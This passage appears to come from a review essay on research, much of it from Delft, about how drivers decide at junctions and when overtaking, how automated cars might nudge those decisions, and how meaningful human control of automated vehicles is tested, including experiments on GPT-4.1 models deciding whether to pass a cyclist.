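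The researchers had fitted the model without data from the two nudge conditions, so these conditions tested how well it predicted new data. It reproduced the pattern of choices and most of the response times. Its clearest error came after a deceleration nudge, when it predicted that Stay decisions would take 0.3 to 0.4 s longer than the actual average of 1.6 s. Drivers often decided early to stay, when the evidence for staying was still weak in the model.

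Zgonnikov and colleagues also used the model to simulate manoeuvres that no driver had seen. They started the car 90 m away with a TTA of 6 s, and varied the deceleration from 0.5 to 5 m/s² and its duration from 0.1 to 2.5 s. Stronger and longer decelerations generally produced more Go decisions, but slowed both Go and Stay decisions. Even when the car slowed from 15 to 2.5 m/s, the model predicted that only 98% of drivers would go. The remaining 2% had decided early to stay, and the model does not include changes of mind. Real drivers presumably would reconsider, so a car that relied on this model could misjudge a driver who hesitates.

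### No effect on overtaking

Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024, *In the driver's mind*) tested nudges on a simulated rural two-lane road. Thirty people drove behind a slow car and pulled out to see whether they could overtake. An oncoming car then appeared 240 or 280 m away and either kept its speed or braked for two seconds and sped back up over the next two. It braked at 2.5 m/s² in the weak nudge and at 5 m/s² in the strong one.

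The study also tested whether it matters who participants think is driving the oncoming car. In one session they believed it was automated, and in the other they believed the experimenter was driving it from a second simulator, which was in fact unconnected.

Across 3,438 manoeuvres, neither nudge had a detectable effect on the decision to overtake (p = 0.56 and 0.51) or on its timing. Drivers on average also showed no sign of treating the automated car differently from the supposedly human-driven one. The nudges lasted longer than those in the left-turn experiment, and the strong one also involved harder braking, so weak manoeuvres are an unlikely explanation. Mohammad and colleagues suspect that the nudges failed because of the distance, which was at least three times as great. People may be unable to see such changes of speed from that far away, or the simulator's screen may have been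 too coarse to show them.

In the fitted model, drift depends mostly on distance. The 40 m difference between the two starting distances affects it about five times as much as the 4 s difference between the two TTAs, and a brief deceleration changes distance very little. A constant boundary was again sufficient. The starting bias depended on the driver's own speed, with faster drivers leaning more towards overtaking.

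The two experiments do not support nudging as a general way to influence drivers. It worked at one simulated junction at 80 m, with young participants recruited on a university campus. An automated car that relied on nudging to determine an overtaking driver's decision could badly mispredict what the driver would do.

### How well the models hold up elsewhere

In *Knowing When to Move* (2026), Felix van Waveren, a master's student whom Zgonnikov supervised, applied the same kind of model to narrow passages, where two cars meet and neither has priority. The data came from 36 people in a laboratory and 175 online, who watched three-second videos and pressed a key to drive or wait. A constant boundary was enough here too. Models fitted to the laboratory data reproduced the main patterns in the online data without refitting, but they underestimated how often people responded slowly, especially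 in ambiguous situations. The thesis also applied the model to the left-turn nudging data, but only after refitting its parameters. This shows that the same form of model can fit both tasks, which is a weaker result than if a model fitted to one task had predicted the other.

Drivers' decisions are harder to model in emergencies. In *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues, including Zgonnikov, put 58 drivers in a simulator where another car cut in, braked hard or swerved to reveal an obstacle. When a car cut in, 54 drivers braked and four steered away, but when the car ahead braked hard, nine braked and 49 steered. Huang and colleagues write that their model predicts such decisions accurately. Bontje and colleagues, however, note in their review that it captured the steering choices after hard braking but not after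 cut-ins.

The review covers 28 publications and finds mixed support for shrinking boundaries. Two of the studies estimated the boundary separately for each traffic situation and found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate TTAs. A boundary that only shrinks as the car approaches cannot produce that pattern. Even where a shrinking boundary improves the fit, the improvement does not prove that drivers lower their standard of evidence, because a growing sense of urgency could affect the drift instead.

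Accumulation models have also performed worse than other models in some comparisons. In one study of pedestrians, an accumulation model reused without refitting matched the data in fewer conditions than a choice model with a perceptual threshold. In a study of braking, an accumulation model performed better than threshold models but worse than a statistical regression. Most of the 28 publications did not test their models beyond the data used to fit them. Bontje and colleagues disclose that 23 of the 28 share at least one author with the review, so there are still few independent checks.

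In a 2024 left-turn study by Bontje and Zgonnikov, included in the review, drivers also rated their confidence. Choices and response times were not enough to tell whether a model should use a single running score or two scores racing each other, one for each option. The confidence ratings favoured a single score that keeps accumulating evidence after the decision. This supports the criticism that a model leaves out part of what drivers do if it stops at the first decision.

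### Influence and the driver's control

The word "nudge" comes from behavioural economics. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use it for a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour, forbids no option and is easy to avoid. The term fits here in that a driver who sees the oncoming car slow down can still wait. Zgonnikov and colleagues say the idea only loosely inspired their work and that researchers need to adapt it to traffic more rigorously.

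They suggest that nudging could help a hesitating driver and stop an ordinary encounter from becoming dangerous, but they do not recommend it for real cars. Their nudges were "ambiguous by design", since the car briefly seems to yield and then asserts its priority. Other studies have found that ambiguous signals from automated cars do harm. In the worked example, the ambiguity would lead a driver who trusted the TTA at the slowest point to expect almost a second more than the car would allow. Some participants complained about the deceleration nudge, and passengers in the automated car might dislike it too.

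Zgonnikov and colleagues do not address whether a nudged driver has more or less control over the turn. They recorded what drivers chose, how quickly, and whether they objected, but not whether drivers understood what the car was doing or felt that the decision was their own. They do raise an ethical concern about scale, citing the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Even mundane behaviour can have large effects, good or bad, when a great many automated cars share it.

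## Testing whether automated driving is under meaningful human control

In several other studies with Delft colleagues, Zgonnikov has tried to test for meaningful human control directly. Some compare drivers' reported experience of control with how they drive. Others test whether a vehicle's actions fit the reasons of the people those actions affect. The lead authors are Ashwin George and Lucas Suryana, and Zgonnikov is a co-author.

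Suryana doubts any system will ever pass such a test completely. Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which Zgonnikov co-supervised, includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

### Interviews with Tesla drivers

An early attempt reused interviews collected for another study. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched transcripts from 99 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta for passages where a driver mentioned braking, accelerating, changing lanes or keeping in lane close to a word such as "safe" or "trust". If they judged that the car had done what the driver wanted, they counted it as tracking the driver's reasons.

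Drivers described feeling unsafe in 37 passages, and in all of them the car had failed to do what they wanted. But it had also failed in 13 of the 54 passages where they felt safe. Some of these drivers were confident that they could take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others assumed that the car had made the better choice, including a driver who doubted a lane change until the new lane proved faster.

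The result for feeling unsafe is partly due to the method. The researchers judged both the driver's feeling and the car's tracking of his reasons from the same remark, and a driver who explains why he felt unsafe will usually mention something the car did wrong. The 13 exceptions are more informative, because they show that a driver can feel safe in a car that is not tracking his reasons.

### A car that steers towards a motorcyclist

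George and colleagues wrote questions specifically about meaningful human control and put them to 24 drivers in a simulator. The drivers, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. Each drive lasted about 100 seconds on a rural two-lane road. The car kept to 50 km/h and the drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer. They had to use the opposite lane to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding five oncoming ones.

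The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering. In haptic shared control, driver and automation steer together, and the driver feels the automation's force on the wheel and can push against it. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

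Cars on sale have differed in a similar way. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) report in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that, at the time of their study, lane-centring in Ford and Nissan systems stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but lane-centring in Tesla and General Motors systems did not.

Each participant drove once without automation and then four times in each mode, in random order. In every automated drive, the car's planned path led into a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect him, and no warning sounded. A second motorcyclist was in no danger, and the threatened one's position changed between drives. Participants had been told that the system was still in development and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely, so they expected trouble, unlike a driver whose car has worked well for months.

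### Turning the properties into questions

After each automated drive, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 10. George and colleagues derived five of the statements from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed.

| Property | What the driver rated |
|---|---|
| 2. Compatible representations | Whether the car understood the driver's intentions |
| | Whether the driver understood the car's behaviour |
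| | Whether they were working towards the same goal |
| 3. Ability and authority | Whether the driver had sufficient control |
| 4. Links to responsible humans | Whether the driver felt responsible for the driving task |

Two more statements covered safety and trust. George and colleagues left out property 1, the moral ODD, because they were studying how the driver and automation interact and had given both control modes the same domain. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a car like this should overtake on such a road.

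The questions also cover only part of the other properties. The study measured whether drivers felt in control, but not whether they had the attention and spare capacity to use that control. The question on responsibility covers the driver's own awareness of it, not whether an investigator could trace a crash back to the right person.

George and colleagues then predicted how the ratings would relate to behaviour. For example, they expected drivers to feel less understood when the automation and the driver pushed the wheel in opposite directions, and to feel more in control when they reacted quickly.

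### What the drivers did and felt

The two modes differed as predicted on four of eight measures. Compared with traded control, haptic shared control brought:

- faster reactions to the failure, by 1.33 standard deviations
- lower peak steering force, by 0.57
- a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist, by 0.35
- more takeovers, by 1.37

The results for steering force and time to collision are the easiest to interpret, because the researchers measured them the same way in both modes. They defined reactions and takeovers differently in each mode, which may explain some of the large differences in those results. A reaction or takeover meant that the automation had lost authority over the wheel under traded control, but that driver and automation had begun to push against each other under shared control. The modes did not differ detectably in the average conflict between steering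 forces, the rate of steering reversals, the smoothness of the drive or the distance from the planned path.

Predicting feelings from behaviour was much less successful. The data confirmed only one of 15 predicted links: drivers felt less understood when there was more conflict in the steering forces (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). This result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 15 links at once, which would require a p-value below about 0.003.

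Slower reactions were also significantly associated with a stronger sense of control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what one would expect. This result would not remain significant after the same correction. If it is real, it is a problem for measuring control by asking drivers, because a driver who reacts late to a motorcyclist has less control over what happens, even if he reports feeling in control.

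George and colleagues consider whether a strong sense of control made drivers complacent. This explanation does not fit the comparison between modes, since drivers rated their control higher and also reacted faster under shared control. They also suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may make drivers feel that they are doing more. The experiment did not test either explanation.

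In an exploratory analysis, drivers rated shared control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. Their ratings for feeling understood and feeling responsible did not differ detectably between the modes, and they felt fairly responsible in both. Telling people that they must supervise a system may be enough to make them feel responsible, even if the system limits what they can do about a failure. George and colleagues connect this with the earlier Delft research on unfair blame after crashes.

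The drivers' written comments help explain the ratings. Some felt they lost control when steering forces went against their intentions, and several had trouble readjusting after abrupt takeovers. One driver felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force a move on him, and another felt this way when traded control left him physically disengaged from the wheel.

### Feeling understood by a car that does not adapt

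The automation in this experiment followed a recorded path with fixed settings, so it could not understand drivers or adapt its path to them. George and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that low conflict in the steering can make people feel understood "even in the absence of real adaptive behaviour".

The main difficulty with using such ratings as evidence of meaningful human control is that a manufacturer could raise the score for feeling understood by making the wheel easier to turn, while the automation kept steering towards motorcyclists. In the experiment, the car avoided them only when the driver intervened. A test of whether the automation itself tracked reasons would have to change what the driver wanted, or what other road users needed, and check whether the planned path changed too.

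George and colleagues list further limits. Their participants were a small, uniform group from the university community, and people may take risks in a simulator they would not take on a road. The controllers were deliberately simple, with no warnings or takeover requests, and one question cannot capture a complex idea like responsibility. They present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, which manufacturers and regulators could adapt, and not as general findings about drivers.

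They recommend making it effortless for drivers to intervene, using touch, sight or sound to communicate the automation's planned actions, and making clear who has authority. The advantages of shared control somewhat support the first recommendation. The advice on visual and auditory signals has less support because the experiment did not compare cars with and without them.

### Whose reasons should a car follow?

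Researchers can examine the car's decisions instead of asking drivers how they feel, but they then need to know which reasons those decisions should respond to. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They identified 13 kinds of reasons in the answers, including safety, legal compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness and local driving customs.

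The experts also watched a video based on a real drive with Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. The car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The opposite lane is empty, and the researchers added a passenger who is due at an important meeting. Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind. Others thought it should overtake, because following for a long time could annoy drivers behind, unsettle the cyclist and even be dangerous.

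Safety appeared on both sides of the argument. For some experts it was a reason to avoid the manoeuvre, and for others a reason to get it over with. Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews:

- A car must always put safety first.
- If strict obedience to the law obstructs legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should act pragmatically, provided that safety is fully maintained.
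- Obeying the law should remain the default, with limited exceptions that can be justified.

### Scoring a path against human reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned the cyclist case into a calculation. They chose three people whose reasons matter and assigned each a single reason. A policymaker wants the car to obey the lane markings, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable.

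Each person's satisfaction is a number between 0 and 1, calculated at every moment and averaged over the path:

- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car is on its own side of the road. If it is d metres over the centre line, the score is e^(−0.2d).
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has followed the cyclist for longer than the driver's patience lasts. After t more seconds it is e^(−0.2t).
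- The cyclist's score falls in the same way when the car comes too close and when it follows for too long. The two effects are multiplied together.

The total score for a path T is

S(T) = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the average scores of the policymaker, driver and cyclist. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each person counts, and add up to 1. B, a balance factor, equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if any weight is 0.

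In the worked scenario, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car follows, and its score drops as the driver and cyclist tire of the situation. When the score falls below 0.7, the system generates alternatives, which are to stay behind or to overtake with a small, medium or large gap. This trigger comes from a companion method described in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025). The method can trigger replanning without changing the car's existing planner or controller.

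With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favours overtaking with the large gap, while giving more to the policymaker favours staying behind. Small changes in the weights can abruptly change which path scores highest.

The low score for staying behind comes largely from the formulas. One metre over the centre line reduces the policymaker's score to 0.82, and one second of lost patience reduces the driver's score by the same amount. After five such seconds, the driver's score is 0.37. Following for a long time also lowers the cyclist's score, so waiting is penalised twice. Suryana and colleagues cite research showing that long following makes drivers impatient and cyclists uneasy, but they give no evidence that a metre and a second should lower the scores equally.

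The winning path passes closest to the cyclist, which also fits poorly with the guideline from the expert interviews that safety always comes first. A weighted sum allows this because time saved for the driver can make up for less clearance. One remedy would be to reject any path that fails a minimum safety requirement before adding up the scores.

The balance factor, B, also does little to protect the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues included it so that no one's reasons would be ignored, but for any given weights it is the same for every path, so it cannot change how the paths rank. If the cyclist's reasons have a tiny weight, every path gets a low total score, and the car can still choose the path that suits everyone else.

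The method makes such trade-offs visible, so a regulator could see which weights would justify a car's choice without access to the manufacturer's source code. Suryana and colleagues say it does not endorse breaking traffic rules or determine the right weights. They also recognise that a police officer may regard crossing the line as simply illegal, rather than as something that gets worse with each metre. They have not yet asked drivers, cyclists or policymakers whether the scores represent their reasons.

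### CARE-Drive and vision-language models

The scoring method needs a set of candidate paths to compare. Some newer driving systems instead use vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in text. These models can give a reason for every decision, but that reason may be a rationalisation that had no influence on the decision. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating human reasons in a model's instructions changes its decisions. Zgonnikov is the last of the paper's nine authors.

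They gave three OpenAI models a simulated dashboard image of the cyclist scene, with written details such as speeds and distances, and had them choose between overtaking and staying behind. In some runs the instructions also included all thirteen kinds of reasons from the expert interviews, and the model had to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons against one another. The table gives the number of decisions to overtake in 30 runs on an empty road.

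| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Human reasons, think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Human reasons, compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, no model ever overtook, even when told to think step by step or compare the options. The added text clearly changed the decisions, but the models may not have been responding to the reasons in it. The instructions allowed the models to weigh legality against other aims, and they may simply have treated this as permission to cross the line. All thirteen reasons were always present together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

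Suryana and colleagues then added an oncoming vehicle and tested GPT-4.1 with instructions to compare both options. They varied five factors across 120 combinations and ran each combination 30 times. A longer time to collision with the oncoming vehicle raised the estimated probability of overtaking from 12% to 74% across the range tested. A car waiting behind raised it from 12% to 35%. A passenger in a hurry lowered it to 6%, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The time already spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect.

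The length of the explanation had an even larger effect than the time to collision. When limited to a few sentences of explanation, the model almost never overtook in front of an oncoming vehicle. On an empty road, the same limit raised overtaking from 77% to 97%. The length of an explanation is not a moral reason for or against passing a cyclist, so it should not affect the decisions of a system that tracks reasons.

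Longer explanations also take more time. With an oncoming vehicle and no limit on the length of its answer, the model took nearly 20 seconds on average to respond, and the traffic would have changed by then. Short answers took about six seconds. The researchers used short answers when they connected the model to a simulated car, which overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind when a vehicle was coming.

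The standard for a correct decision is also questionable. *CARE-Drive* treats overtaking as the choice of a "clear majority" of experts, but the interview questions behind this standard asked what road users would do, and only some experts volunteered a view on what the car should do. The experts were also judging a road with an empty opposite lane. Yet with the instructions to compare both options, the model still overtook in 93% of runs with an oncoming vehicle. Suryana and colleagues describe this as agreement with expert judgement and chose those instructions partly for that reason.

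In the abstract, Suryana and colleagues present the method as a test of whether reasons causally influence decisions, but in the discussion they disclaim any causal finding and describe systematic associations. Comparing results with and without the added text does support a causal claim about the text as a whole. To show that a model responds to a particular reason, researchers would have to remove or reverse that reason while leaving the rest of the instructions unchanged. They would also need to repeat the test on current models, because cost and limited access led Suryana and colleagues to leave out newer ones such as GPT-5.2.
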